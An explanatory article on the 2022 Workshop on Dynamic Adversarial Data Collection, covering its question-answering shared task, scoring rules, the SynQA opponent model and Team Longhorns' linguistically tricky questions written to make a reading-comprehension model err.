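# The 2022 Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and its shared task on question answering

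## Collecting data with a model in the loop, and the workshop of July 2022

Dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC) is a method of building datasets for training and testing language models. An annotator writes examples, which a model answers immediately, and tries to find ones that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. The process is "dynamic" because researchers replace the model once a better one exists and then collect more data. Most datasets in natural language processing (NLP) were built without a model in the loop. People wrote or labelled examples, and researchers turned them into fixed training and test sets.

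The first workshop on the method met in Seattle on 14 July 2022. Teams in its competition tried to make a question-answering model fail and to supply better training data. Every model in the competition and in the workshop's papers dates from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates don't show how well later systems perform. The work is still of interest for how people found the errors and what the collected examples were good for.

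### Two tasks

The competition used extractive question answering, in which a model receives a passage and a question and must answer by selecting one continuous stretch of the passage, called a span. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, illustrated the task with a paragraph that defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct span is "gravity". To find it, a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote all 107,785 questions in the dataset, also called SQuAD, about 536 Wikipedia articles. Software can easily grade the answers by comparing the words the model selected with those a person selected. However, the format excludes yes-or-no questions and answers pieced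 together from two places.

Much of the work before the workshop and several of the workshop's papers concern natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a text and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the text, contradicts it or is neutral. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the instructions for SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset. If the text is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors follows from it, the hypothesis that the pets are on a couch contradicts it, and the hypothesis that puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral.

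### One round of collection

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure for questions and used it to build a dataset now known as AdversarialQA. The annotator reads a passage, types a question about it and highlights the span that answers it. The software sends the passage and the question, without the highlighted answer, to the model in the loop, which returns its own span. The software then compares the two spans by word overlap, loosely enough that "New York City" matches "New York". If the spans match, the model's answer counts as correct and the annotator tries another question. If they do not, the question goes forward for checking.

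*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) includes several such exchanges from the competition. One passage, about discs of dust around other stars, distinguishes wide belts, with radii of more than 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), from narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 AU and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt with sharp boundaries and a radius between 80 and 90 AU. The model selected "narrow belts". The correct answer is "wide", because the radius is more than 50 AU, but the question's wording closely resembles the passage's description of narrow belts.

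When the annotator and the model disagree, either may be wrong. The question may be ambiguous, or the annotator may have highlighted the wrong words, so other people have to check it. Bartolo and colleagues had three more people answer each question in their validation and test sets, and kept the question if at least one of them gave the annotator's answer. Between 12% and 17% of the questions failed, and failures were most common among questions written against the strongest model. Stronger models lead annotators to write more complicated questions, which some people answer wrongly even when the questions are sound, so the check cannot separate flawed questions from difficult ones. Bartolo and colleagues accepted that they were throwing out some valid questions.

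For NLI the steps differ a little. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the annotator receives a passage and a target label, say "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis to fit. The screen then shows the model's probability for each label. If the model is wrong, two other people judge the example, and a third breaks any tie. One passage contrasted melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand fighting, with ranged weapons. Asked for a contradiction, the annotator wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this as following from the passage. One checker called it a contradiction, another called it neutral, and the third sided with the annotator. The example went into the dataset, though the neutral reading is also plausible.

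Researchers use the surviving questions in two ways. The first is to measure current models, either by the model error rate, which is the share of an annotator's questions that the model gets wrong, or by setting the questions aside as a test for any model. The second is to train the next model on what the current one cannot do. However, questions that one model failed may be a poor test of a different model, and training on trick questions may not help with ordinary ones.

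### Why fixed tests were wearing out

Researchers took up this laborious procedure because models were reaching human scores on fixed tests faster than anyone could write new ones. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018, stayed difficult for models for about a year. Its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, appeared in May 2019. By 29 December 2020, a single Microsoft model had passed the human average on SuperGLUE, by 89.9 to 89.8, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper describing it. A higher average does not mean a higher score on every task, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out, but SuperGLUE had little room left to measure progress.

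Few researchers thought that these models understood language as well as people do, and there was good evidence that they did not. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI without showing it the first sentence of each pair. This should have made the task impossible, but the classifier chose the right label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. It succeeded because the crowdworkers often used "nobody" or "no" to write contradictions and often added a purpose or a cause to write neutral sentences. More capable models also benefited from these habits. One scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but only 72.7% on the examples that the simple classifier had missed.

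Question answering had a similar weakness. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages without changing the questions. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%.

Putting a live model in the loop changes what annotators are paid for. In ordinary collection, they can earn the fee with the quickest acceptable sentence, and quick sentences are full of giveaways. If the model has already learned a giveaway, a sentence that contains it will usually fail to fool the model, and the annotator has to think of something else. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) compares this to an oral exam, in which a student who has memorised facts faces questions that nobody could have prepared for.

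### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset by Nie and colleagues, was an early large test of the idea. They collected it in three rounds, using BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, as the target model in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger related model from 2019, in the other two. They retrained RoBERTa for each round with the examples from earlier rounds. They also kept several copies of it and picked one at random for each turn, so that annotators could not simply exploit the quirks of a single copy.

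| Round | Model in the loop | Source of passages | Training examples | Error rate after checking | Average attempts per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The models did become harder to beat. The slight rise in the error rate in the third round probably reflects the new kinds of passage, since on Wikipedia passages alone the rate fell again, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues noted that error rates compare models fairly only if the annotators and the texts stay the same. After the first round, they raised the limit on attempts from five to ten, which allows more failed attempts on difficult passages to be counted and may explain some of the drop in the error rate.

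The test sets contain only checked examples that the model in the loop got wrong, so the BERT model used in round one scores zero on that round's test set. A more informative comparison is a RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds and the older datasets, which scored 73.8% on the round-one test, 48.9% on round two and 44.4% on round three. Guessing would give 33% on each.

Nie and colleagues also repeated the experiment of showing a model only the hypothesis, without the text. A model trained on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI, scored between 29% and 33% on the three tests, so the old giveaways didn't help. Adding ANLI's own examples to the training data raised the scores to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. In the last two rounds, that is within three points of the model's scores with the passage included. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests were, and they may be right,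 but it also means that adversarial writing had left new giveaways.

### Dynabench

Collecting data in this way needs a website that can run a large model and return its answer within moments. Facebook, now Meta, launched one called Dynabench on 24 September 2020. The idea of setting people against a live model was older, but Dynabench added scale and a single platform for many tasks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described the first four tasks: question answering, NLI, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and hate speech detection. Annotators could see the model's answer and which words had most influenced it. A year after the launch, Facebook AI (2021) opened the platform to any researcher who wanted to set up a task.

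The competition ran there. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) described the work from the annotators' side. The platform gave annotators a random passage of about 160 words, which they could use or skip. For each question that beat the model, they had to explain the question and guess why the model had failed.

Kiela and colleagues reported that, after human checking, the models had failed on between 33% and 44% of the examples, depending on the task. Their figure for NLI, 33.24%, is hard to reconcile with the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues gave for the three rounds of ANLI, which make up nearly all of the same examples. Kiela and colleagues also reported that an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and that the cost should rise as models improve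 and more attempts fail. Annotators might focus on the latest model's weak spot while new models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds, so they advised testing on every round and on good fixed tests. They had no full answer to the worry that the data might suit only the models that had been in the loop. They proposed using several different models at once but conceded that this would not guarantee that the data suited future models.

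MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs machine learning benchmarks, later took over development of the platform. By then the platform had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples.

### The workshop

The workshop took place at the Hyatt Regency in Seattle, alongside the 2022 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its general chairs were Max Bartolo of University College London, Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford, Pedro Rodriguez of Facebook's research laboratory FAIR, Katerina Margatina of Sheffield, Tristan Thrush of Hugging Face, and Robin Jia of the University of Southern California. Pontus Stenetorp, Adina Williams and Douwe Kiela advised them. Six of these nine had co-written the Dynabench paper, so the meeting was largely called by the method's advocates, though they also let a critic speak.

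The preface to DADC's proceedings, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), lists three themes that the organisers thought under-explored. One was how to motivate people to find a model's weaknesses creatively. Another was how people and machines can cooperate to produce the most useful data. This theme extends beyond contests, since a model can also help the annotator write. The remaining theme was how the interaction can improve models' robustness and fairness as well as their ordinary scores.

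Five invited speakers discussed different aspects of these. Anna Rogers of the University of Copenhagen surveyed the kinds of question in existing datasets. Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland spoke about incentives for expert writers, and Sherry Tongshuang Wu of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about the ways a model can help annotators. Lora Aroyo of Google argued for judging data with the same rigour that engineers apply to software. Sam Bowman of New York University argued that adversarially collected test sets do not work as benchmarks. Williams then moderated a panel on the future of data collection with all five speakers, Kiela, and Swabha Swayamdipta, one of the researchers behind the SNLI experiment with the hidden sentence.

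The proceedings list eight papers, two of them from teams in the competition. Margaret Li and Julian Michael won the best-paper award for *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*. Jason Phang and colleagues asked whether adversarial test sets are fair to models, and Yifan Ding and colleagues examined errors in answer keys. Ruixiang Cui and colleagues studied the trouble models have with words such as "most" and "some", and Sudeshna Das and Jiaul Paik studied attacks on systems that pick out names in text. Siddhartha Datta and colleagues wrote about a tool for changing what users see on their screens.

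According to the online timetable (DADC, 2022), three teams presented their work that afternoon: Fireworks, Longhorns and Supersamplers. Only Fireworks and Longhorns had papers in the proceedings. Both had entered the track for annotators, where the winner was the team with the highest model error rate after an expert had removed invalid questions.

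## The shared task's tracks, scoring rules and opponent model

The DADC Workshop's *Call for Participation* (2022) announced three tracks: Track 1 for better annotators, Track 2 for better training data and Track 3 for better models. There was also an overall category for the best performance across all three. Teams could enter a single track and did not have to write a paper. The questions from Track 1 would serve as the test for the other two tracks, so Track 1 had to come first and its questions had to be sound.

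The organisers later moved most of the dates. The DADC Workshop's *Second Call for Participation* (2022) repeated the original timetable, but the workshop's rules page, *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), gives participants more time.

| Step | Original date (2022) | Revised date (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 25 April | 22 May |
| Official questions for Track 1 | 2–15 May | 2–22 May |
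| Entries for Track 2 due | 3 June | 13 June |
| Entries for Track 3 due | 3 June | none given |
| Papers about the entries due | 10 June | 13 June |
| Results | 17 June | 14 July |

### Writing the hundred questions

Before the official round, each team in Track 1 opened an official account on Dynabench but practised from other accounts or in the site's sandbox mode, where it could question the model as often as it liked and look for patterns in the failures. The official round would use new passages, but the organisers promised to keep the same model, so anything a team learned about it would still apply.

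In the official round, teams received random passages, which they could skip, and had to explain each question that beat the model. In reply to Kovatchev, who wrote for the team Longhorns, Bartolo said that a team could ask as many questions as it liked about one passage (Kovatchev, 2022, *Questions about the DADC shared task*). Bartolo expected teams to find a "sweet spot", because each question would teach them more about how the model handled that passage, but new difficult questions would become harder to think of.

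The first 100 questions a team submitted from the official account counted, whether or not they beat the model. Teams could not retract a question or submit questions about a passage they had already used in sandbox mode. Without these restrictions, a team could have tried out twenty questions on a passage and entered only the one that worked. AdversarialQA's annotators had kept asking until the model failed, but in the shared task each failed attempt used up one of the team's 100 questions.

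### Which questions were valid

After the round closed, an expert checked the questions against a list of rules:

- The question has only one valid answer in the passage.
- The answer is one continuous span, and the team has highlighted the shortest span that answers the question correctly.
- The question does not call for a yes or a no.
- A reader can answer it from the passage without expert knowledge, though it may rely on common sense, such as knowing that the sky is blue.
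- The question concerns the content of the passage and not its structure. "What is the third word in the passage?" is invalid.
- No two successful questions are the same or nearly the same. To ensure this, the organisers required all of a team's successful questions about one passage to have different answers.

Bartolo gave Kovatchev a shorter test, which was that a person who reads the question should select the same answer as the team did. Questions that take several steps could pass it, such as Bartolo's example, "Who is the father of the father of X?" The rule on different answers also limited how far a team could exploit one passage, since the team could not ask in five different ways for a date the model always got wrong.

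### When the model counted as right

During the round itself, software decided whether the model had answered correctly, using word-overlap F1. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the annotator's answer. Recall (R) is the share of the words in the annotator's answer that also appear in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

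Bartolo and colleagues had counted the model as right whenever F1 was above 40%, and Romero Diaz and colleagues give the same threshold for the competition. Suppose the annotator highlights "New York City" and the model selects "New York". Both of the model's words are in the annotator's answer, so precision is 1. The model found two of the annotator's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, and the model counts as right. Swapping the two answers would swap precision and recall, leaving F1 at 0.8.

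The formula simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers, which is 4/5 in this case. With short answers, a single word can therefore decide the outcome. When Longhorns asked the model about belts of dust, it selected "narrow belts", while the team had highlighted "wide". The answers shared no words, so the software recorded a failure. If the team had highlighted "wide belts", the shared word "belts" would have produced an F1 of 0.5, and the software would have accepted the wrong answer.

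A team that thought the software had wrongly credited the model could type "MODELFOOLED" at the start of its explanation and then argue that the model's answer was wrong. Mistakes in the team's favour were also possible. If the annotator highlights one word and the model selects a sensible phrase of four words that includes it, F1 is 2/5, or exactly 40%. The model needs more than 40%, so its answer is marked wrong. Teams had no reason to report these cases, so the expert had to notice them.

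### The opponent

Romero Diaz and colleagues identify the opponent as the model from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a paper led by Bartolo. AdversarialQA has only 30,000 training questions. Bartolo's team wanted many more adversarial questions without paying for them, so they trained a model to generate them.

The passages came from SQuAD's training set. One model estimated how likely each possible span in a passage was to be the answer to some question. BART-Large, a model that generates text, then generated a question for each span that passed a cut-off. In a passage about the actors who have played the Master, a character in *Doctor Who*, the chosen answer was "Derek Jacobi". A version of BART trained only on SQuAD questions generated "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?", which closely follows the passage.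 A version trained only on AdversarialQA generated "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires the reader to work out the order of events.

The AdversarialQA version's questions were more ambitious but less often valid. The researchers read thirty questions from each version and found 23 valid ones from the AdversarialQA version and 28 from a version trained on both kinds of question. They used the version trained on both.

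Six question-answering models, identical except for the random choices made in training, then attempted each generated question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the question and its answer. Otherwise, they replaced the answer with one that at least two models agreed on, or discarded the question if no two agreed. Two models out of six can easily make the same mistake, so this procedure probably let some wrong answers through, but discarding every disputed question would have removed many of the difficult ones. In the researchers' tests, relabelling produced better models than strict filtering.

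The result was 314,811 synthetic questions. The researchers trained a question-answering model, SynQA, on these first and then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They also trained a variant, SynQA-Ext, with another 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages.

To find out whether SynQA was harder to fool, the researchers ran a randomised trial on Dynabench. They assigned each crowdworker to one of four versions of RoBERTa-Large without revealing which one it was. Crowdworkers earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each valid question that the model got wrong, and could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every question that fooled a model.

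| Training data | Crowdworkers | Questions | Validated error rate, all questions together | Validated error rate, averaged over crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| The same, after synthetic questions (SynQA) | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| The same, after more synthetic questions (SynQA-Ext) | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

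Crowdworkers therefore fooled SynQA with 6.7% of their questions, or 8.8% if each crowdworker counts equally. The two figures differ because some people wrote far more questions than others. If one person fools the model once in 50 questions and another fools it once in five, the rate over all 55 questions is 3.6%, but the average of the two people's rates is 11%. The researchers preferred the average because a few productive annotators can't dominate it. By both measures, SynQA's error rate was about half that of the same model without synthetic questions. SynQA-Ext's extra 1.5 million questions didn't help, though with only about 30 people per model, the gap between it and SynQA could be chance.

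Expert checking left some ambiguity. In one question the researchers list as having fooled SynQA, a crowdworker asked which member of Harvard's faculty was in a field closely related to Lisa Randall's. The passage describes Randall and Roy Glauber as physicists and Alyssa Goodman as an astrophysicist. The crowdworker chose Goodman and the model chose Glauber. Either answer is defensible, so an expert who strictly applied the competition's rule of one valid answer might well have rejected the question.

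The teams may not have faced the same version of SynQA as the crowdworkers. The researchers also trained a version based on ELECTRA-Large, another pretrained language model. Its model card, *electra-large-synqa*, by mbartolo, links to a page on Dynabench where people could question it. The competition also ran on Dynabench, and the organisers promised the "current best QA model", so the ELECTRA version is the likelier opponent. Romero Diaz and colleagues do not specify the version, and the researchers never measured how often people fooled the ELECTRA one.

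The ELECTRA version was somewhat stronger on fixed tests. Its F1 was 94.8 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 61.0 on the hardest AdversarialQA questions, where the RoBERTa version averaged 58.0. The opponent in May 2022 therefore answered nearly all ordinary questions about a short passage but still had trouble with questions that people had written to defeat an earlier model.

### What the Track 1 score measures

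The team with the highest validated model error rate (vMER) was to win Track 1. The 2021 trial used the same measure to compare models. Random assignment gave each model a similar mix of people, so differences in error rate could be attributed to the models. In Track 1, different teams faced the same model, so differences in score had to come from their questions or from luck.

Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 40% of questions about what was true on a date between two events in the passage. A team that asks ordinary questions will score about 5%. A team that finds this weakness in practice and asks only those questions will score about 60%. The model's general error rate depends on a mix of questions that neither team tried to represent, so neither score measures it.

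The rules encouraged teams to be selective, letting them study the model for as long as they liked, skip passages that offered no opening and return several times to one that did. Longhorns, which did all of this, reported a model error rate of 62% before the expert's check. That is about nine times the rate at which crowdworkers had fooled SynQA. But the crowdworkers had spent less than two minutes on each question, on average, and had not had weeks to study the model, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a weaker model or more skilled linguists.

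A hundred questions is also a small sample. If each question has an even chance of beating the model, the standard deviation of a team's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The standard deviation of the gap between two such teams is about seven points. A lead of three or four points would therefore be weak evidence that one team had the better method, and even weaker if the teams wrote many similar questions about the same few passages.

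The rules also don't specify whether a rejected question counts in the total. Suppose the model fails on 60 of a team's 100 questions and the expert rejects ten of the 60. The score is 50% if the rejected questions count in the total, and 50 out of 90, or 55.6%, if they don't. Under the first method, an invalid question lowers the score as much as a question the model answers correctly. The second method penalizes it less, so a team has more reason to submit doubtful questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, the formula for the average over crowdworkers divides each person's validated errors by that person's "number of examples", which suggests the first method. However, the paper's text describes vMER as a percentage of "validated examples", which suggests the second.

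### Track 2: ten thousand training examples

Each team in Track 2 had to submit 10,000 training examples in SQuAD's file format. The examples did not have to fool a model, and teams could select them from existing datasets, write them, pay crowdworkers for them or generate them with a model. The organisers supplied datasets and question generators to start from. The model to be trained and the number of examples were fixed, so a team could win only by submitting better examples.

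The organisers promised to train five ELECTRA-Large models on each team's examples, using standard settings and a different random seed for each model. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models. In the 2021 paper, SynQA's F1 on the hardest AdversarialQA questions had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over six seeds, enough to decide a close contest. The organisers kept the seeds secret, which stopped teams from picking examples that happened to work well with a particular seed.

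One part of the Track 1 questions was for choosing which saved copy of each model to use, and another was for the final test. The measure was again word-overlap F1, but without the threshold, so a model that selected "New York" for "New York City" would earn 0.8 for that question instead of a full mark. The team's official result was the median of its three best models. That is always the second-best of the five, as some invented scores show:

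| | Five F1 scores, best first | Three best | Official result | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 61, 58, 57, 52, 40 | 61, 58, 57 | 58 | 53.6 | 57 |
| Team B | 60, 59, 50, 49, 48 | 60, 59, 50 | 59 | 53.2 | 50 |

Team B wins, although Team A has the higher mean and median across all five runs. The rule protects a team from runs that go badly wrong, which can happen when training large models on small datasets, and it ignores a single lucky run. But because a team needs only two good runs out of five, a dataset that trains models unreliably can beat one that trains them well nearly every time. Someone who wanted to use the data afterwards might prefer the reliable one.

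Entrants had to prepare their examples without seeing any of the test questions. When Kovatchev asked whether teams would get a sample to check their work against, Bartolo answered that they would have to work "blind". Bartolo suggested that the closest substitute was a combination of the SQuAD and AdversarialQA development sets, which are set aside for checking models during development. The organisers did plan to release the test passages by the start of Track 1, because teams were not allowed to include them in their training data.

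The test used questions from every team in Track 1, so its content depended on which teams entered and what they tried. If most teams had favoured questions about dates, training data rich in dates would have done well. A team in both tracks had also written some of the test questions and so knew them in advance, though this advantage would have shrunk as more teams took part. If the Track 1 opponent was the ELECTRA version of SynQA, the questions that fooled it were ones that a model closely related to the Track 2 models had answered incorrectly. This difficulty was the same for every entry, so the comparison between teams could still be fair, but the winning data would not necessarily be the best for training a different kind of model.

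### Track 3 and the results

Track 3 seems to have lapsed. Both calls gave it a deadline of 3 June, but the later rules give no deadline or procedure and mention it only as another use for the questions from Track 1. None of the published papers describes a Track 3 entry. Without Track 3, the category for the best performance across all three tracks could not have worked as announced.

There is also little evidence of how the other two tracks ended. The organisers promised to announce the results at the workshop, but a search found no overview paper or final validated scores. Neither is in the workshop's proceedings, and its page in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, lists no later volume. The best evidence for the outcome of Track 1 is the paper by Kovatchev and colleagues, who wrote that Longhorns had finished first but that the expert still had to check the ranking.

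The list of speakers does not establish which teams won. The proceedings call the slot for the three teams' talks "Shared Task Winners' Presentations". In April, Bartolo told Romero (2022), a member of Fireworks, that the winners of each track would give short talks. By July, the organisers had invited all teams with accepted papers to speak for seven minutes and take questions for three, after Romero (2022), in *Accepted papers*, asked what those teams should prepare. Fireworks and Longhorns would therefore have been on the programme for their papers, whether or not they had won. Supersamplers had no paper, which suggests that it was there as a winner, perhaps of Track 2.

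## Team Longhorns and its catalogue of linguistic attacks

Team Longhorns consisted of faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students in linguistics, computer science, electrical engineering and the information school at the University of Texas at Austin. The team ranked first, with an error rate of 62%, but the ranking was still provisional when Kovatchev and eleven co-authors described the team's method in a June 2022 paper.

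The expert's check could have lowered Longhorns' 62% to between 51% and 55%. This would have happened if the expert had rejected 12% to 17% of the team's successes, the share that failed checking in AdversarialQA, and left the rejected questions in the total. Linguists who had read the rules closely may have made fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, but they were also writing stranger questions.

### From a list to a hundred questions

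The team first listed what it expected would be difficult for a question-answering model, drawing on earlier tests of language models and research into how people process sentences.

Some entries on the list concern the meanings of words. For example, every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. If John marries Mary then Mary marries John, but John can love Mary without Mary loving him. Other entries concern the structure of sentences. "John broke the vase" implies that the vase broke, but not that John did, and someone described as a singer and a good man is not necessarily a good singer. The team's examples of negation range from a plain "not" to "I wish I had a boat", which implies that the speaker has no boat. Some questions concern mental states. For example, the reason Maria thinks Sandra is leaving may differ from the reason Sandra is leaving. Others require reasoning beyond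 the language itself, such as working out who would be champion if Mary had not lost the final.

Members divided the list among themselves and tried a small sample of each kind of question on the model. They recorded the model's error rate on each kind and how often a passage had the material needed to write one. Then they picked the most promising kinds for the official round.

The 2022 model handled most question types well, and only a few attacks consistently made it fail more than half the time. Even those did not suit every passage. This is arguably more informative than the 62%, because the team already expected the model to fail the official questions, whereas the pilot covered a wide range of phenomena listed before the team knew which would succeed. Kovatchev and colleagues give no error rate for any single attack, in the pilot or the official round, and no sample sizes. To keep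 the contest fair, they ran no pilots during the official round, and the ones they ran afterward came too late to guide their choice of attacks.

A team could raise its score by waiting for passages that suited its most successful attacks, since skipping a passage lost it only time. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time but suits only one passage in ten, while another succeeds half the time and suits every second passage. At one question per passage, a team would have to look through about 1,000 passages to write a hundred questions with the first attack and about 200 with the second, but it would score about 80% instead of 50%. Longhorns spent five to ten minutes on each passage and wrote several questions about the promising ones. It skipped passages only occasionally, when the subject was very well known, the text was too simple, or there were no competing names to confuse the model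 with, and it could probably have scored higher by skipping more.

Each session had between one and about ten members, who had to agree on every question. They had the impression that bigger groups did better because each person brought a different guess about what the model would do. However, another team, Fireworks, had its worst results with three people in a session.

### Two shortcuts

The model did so well in the pilots that the team suspected it was getting some answers right without using much of the question. Members tested this by asking it nonsense questions.

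One of these questions was not a valid English sentence. The model still answered it, using words next to the part of the passage most similar to the question. This strategy works well in a short passage because the answer to an ordinary question is usually next to similar wording, so a model can find it by matching words.

Another test used a passage about Stephen Austin, who led the American colonisation of Texas in the 1820s. When asked who had won the Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997, the model answered Stephen Austin. It had learned that a "who" question calls for a person, and Austin was the most prominent person in the passage. It similarly answered "how many" questions with a quantity. This shortcut answers every valid "who" question correctly when a passage names only one person, but choosing at random among ten names would be right one time in ten. Most of the competition's passages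 were short and plainly written, with few names, which Kovatchev and colleagues thought had inflated the model's performance.

The nonsense tests show which shortcuts the 2022 model used when a question had no sensible answer, but not whether it used them on sensible questions. The model had to select a span for every question and could not reply that the passage contained no answer. A person who had to pick a name from that passage would also pick Stephen Austin. Testing whether the model used the same shortcuts on sensible questions requires questions that have a correct answer but on which the shortcuts lead to a wrong one.

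The team wrote many of its official questions this way. Members steered the model towards a wrong answer when a passage contained several candidates, and reworded the question to make the shortcuts harder to use when it contained only one.

### The attacks that worked

A distractor is extra information in the question that points towards a wrong answer. In the question about the belt of dust that the model wrongly called narrow, the distractor is the mention of sharp boundaries, which resembles the description of narrow belts. To answer correctly, a reader has to give more weight to the belt's radius than to this resemblance. The comparison is simple. The belt's range of 80 to 90 AU lies outside the 20 to 30 AU of narrow belts and above the 50 AU at which wide belts begin, so the belt is wide.

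The question has a weakness. The passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow belts, so the team's imaginary belt has one property from each class. "Wide" is correct only if the radius determines the class. Most readers would probably accept this, but an expert applying the rule that a question must have one valid answer might have hesitated.

Distractors worked best when the passage contained many candidate answers and the correct one was not the most prominent, for example when a passage named ten people and the answer was a director it mentioned only briefly. Romero Diaz and colleagues, who faced the same model, however, found it good at picking the right name even when the passage contained several others. In one failed attempt, they asked which political associate of Abraham Lincoln knew of Lincoln's illness on the way from Washington to Gettysburg. The model probably succeeded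 because a question like this resembles the sentence that contains the right name, so matching words helps it find the answer. Extra names give the model more wrong answers to choose from, but the question's wording also has to lead it to one of them.

The best example of temporal reasoning concerns the Grand Ole Opry, a country-music radio show from Nashville. The show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. The team asked where it was on 13 June 1935, a date the passage does not mention. A reader has to infer that the show was still at the Hillsboro on that date because it fell between the two moves. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", apparently because "June 13" appears beside that name.

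The 2022 model's error doesn't establish that it could not reason about time, because the question also contains a distractor. The date in the question has the same day and month as the later move. Asking about 4 March 1935 would have required the same reasoning without the matching words, and a correct answer would have indicated that the distractor caused the error. Kovatchev and colleagues report no comparison of this kind, and they acknowledge that the belt question also mixes two attacks, a distractor and a numerical comparison. Mixing attacks is a sensible way to win a contest, but it makes it hard to tell which ability the model lacked. This weakens the team's claim that its high error rate points to specific missing capacities, such as temporal reasoning.

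The ending of a garden-path sentence forces the reader to go back and reinterpret the beginning. The team's list includes "Who is the director of the movie directing?", which seems to ask for the director's name until the last word. The team based another question on a passage about the musicians Buddy Holly, Ritchie Valens, J. P. Richardson and Dion. Until its final word, the question appears to ask for the person Holly approached along with Valens and Richardson, which is Dion. The final word changes the question to who called that person, so the correct answer is Holly, but the model answered "Dion".

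Coreference questions require the reader to work out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to. In one passage, the founders of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, worry about their own deaths. The team asked, in effect, whose deaths these were. The answer is "their", which refers to the founders, but the model returned a prominent name.

The team also exploited lists. When asked for all nine composers in a list, the model gave only the first three, which the sentence structure separated from the rest. The scoring rule could have spoiled this attack. If each name counted as one word, the three names would have scored an F1 of 0.5 against the full nine, enough for the software to accept the incomplete answer. The team would then have had to contest the result. Another version asked for the members of a list that met some condition, such as the two actors who were male. Those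 members had to be adjacent because the answer had to be one continuous span.

The team's example of common sense is a question about an imaginary Boeing 737-300C. According to the passage, the C in "737-200C" stands for cargo. To answer the question, the model has to split the name into its parts and apply the rule to a new case. This is closer to analogy than to what most people mean by common sense, but the team is surely right that people find it easy.

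The attacks differed a good deal in how many passages they suited. For several of them, Kovatchev and colleagues describe no separate result.

| Attack | How often a passage allowed it | Result against the 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Often | Among the most successful, especially with many candidates |
| Garden-path questions | More often than numerical or temporal questions | The model often coped, even with complex sentences |
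| Numerical reasoning | Less often than garden-path questions | No separate result |
| Temporal reasoning | Rarely, since it needs several dates and events | Very successful |
| Coreference | Rarely, since it needs several people or things and an unclear reference | No separate result |
| Lists | Rarely, in a single short passage | No separate result |
| Common sense | Not stated | No separate result |

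The team attributed the weak results of garden-path questions to the short passages and to the model's frequent ability to guess the answer from the type of question. If a passage names only one person, the model can misread a "who" question completely and still answer it correctly.

### Whether unusual questions are fair

Kovatchev and colleagues knew that people seldom ask questions like these. They point out that speakers normally cooperate with their listeners by talking about what is relevant, avoiding difficult constructions and arranging information so that it is easy to follow. If the team's best attacks have anything in common, they write, it is a departure from these habits.

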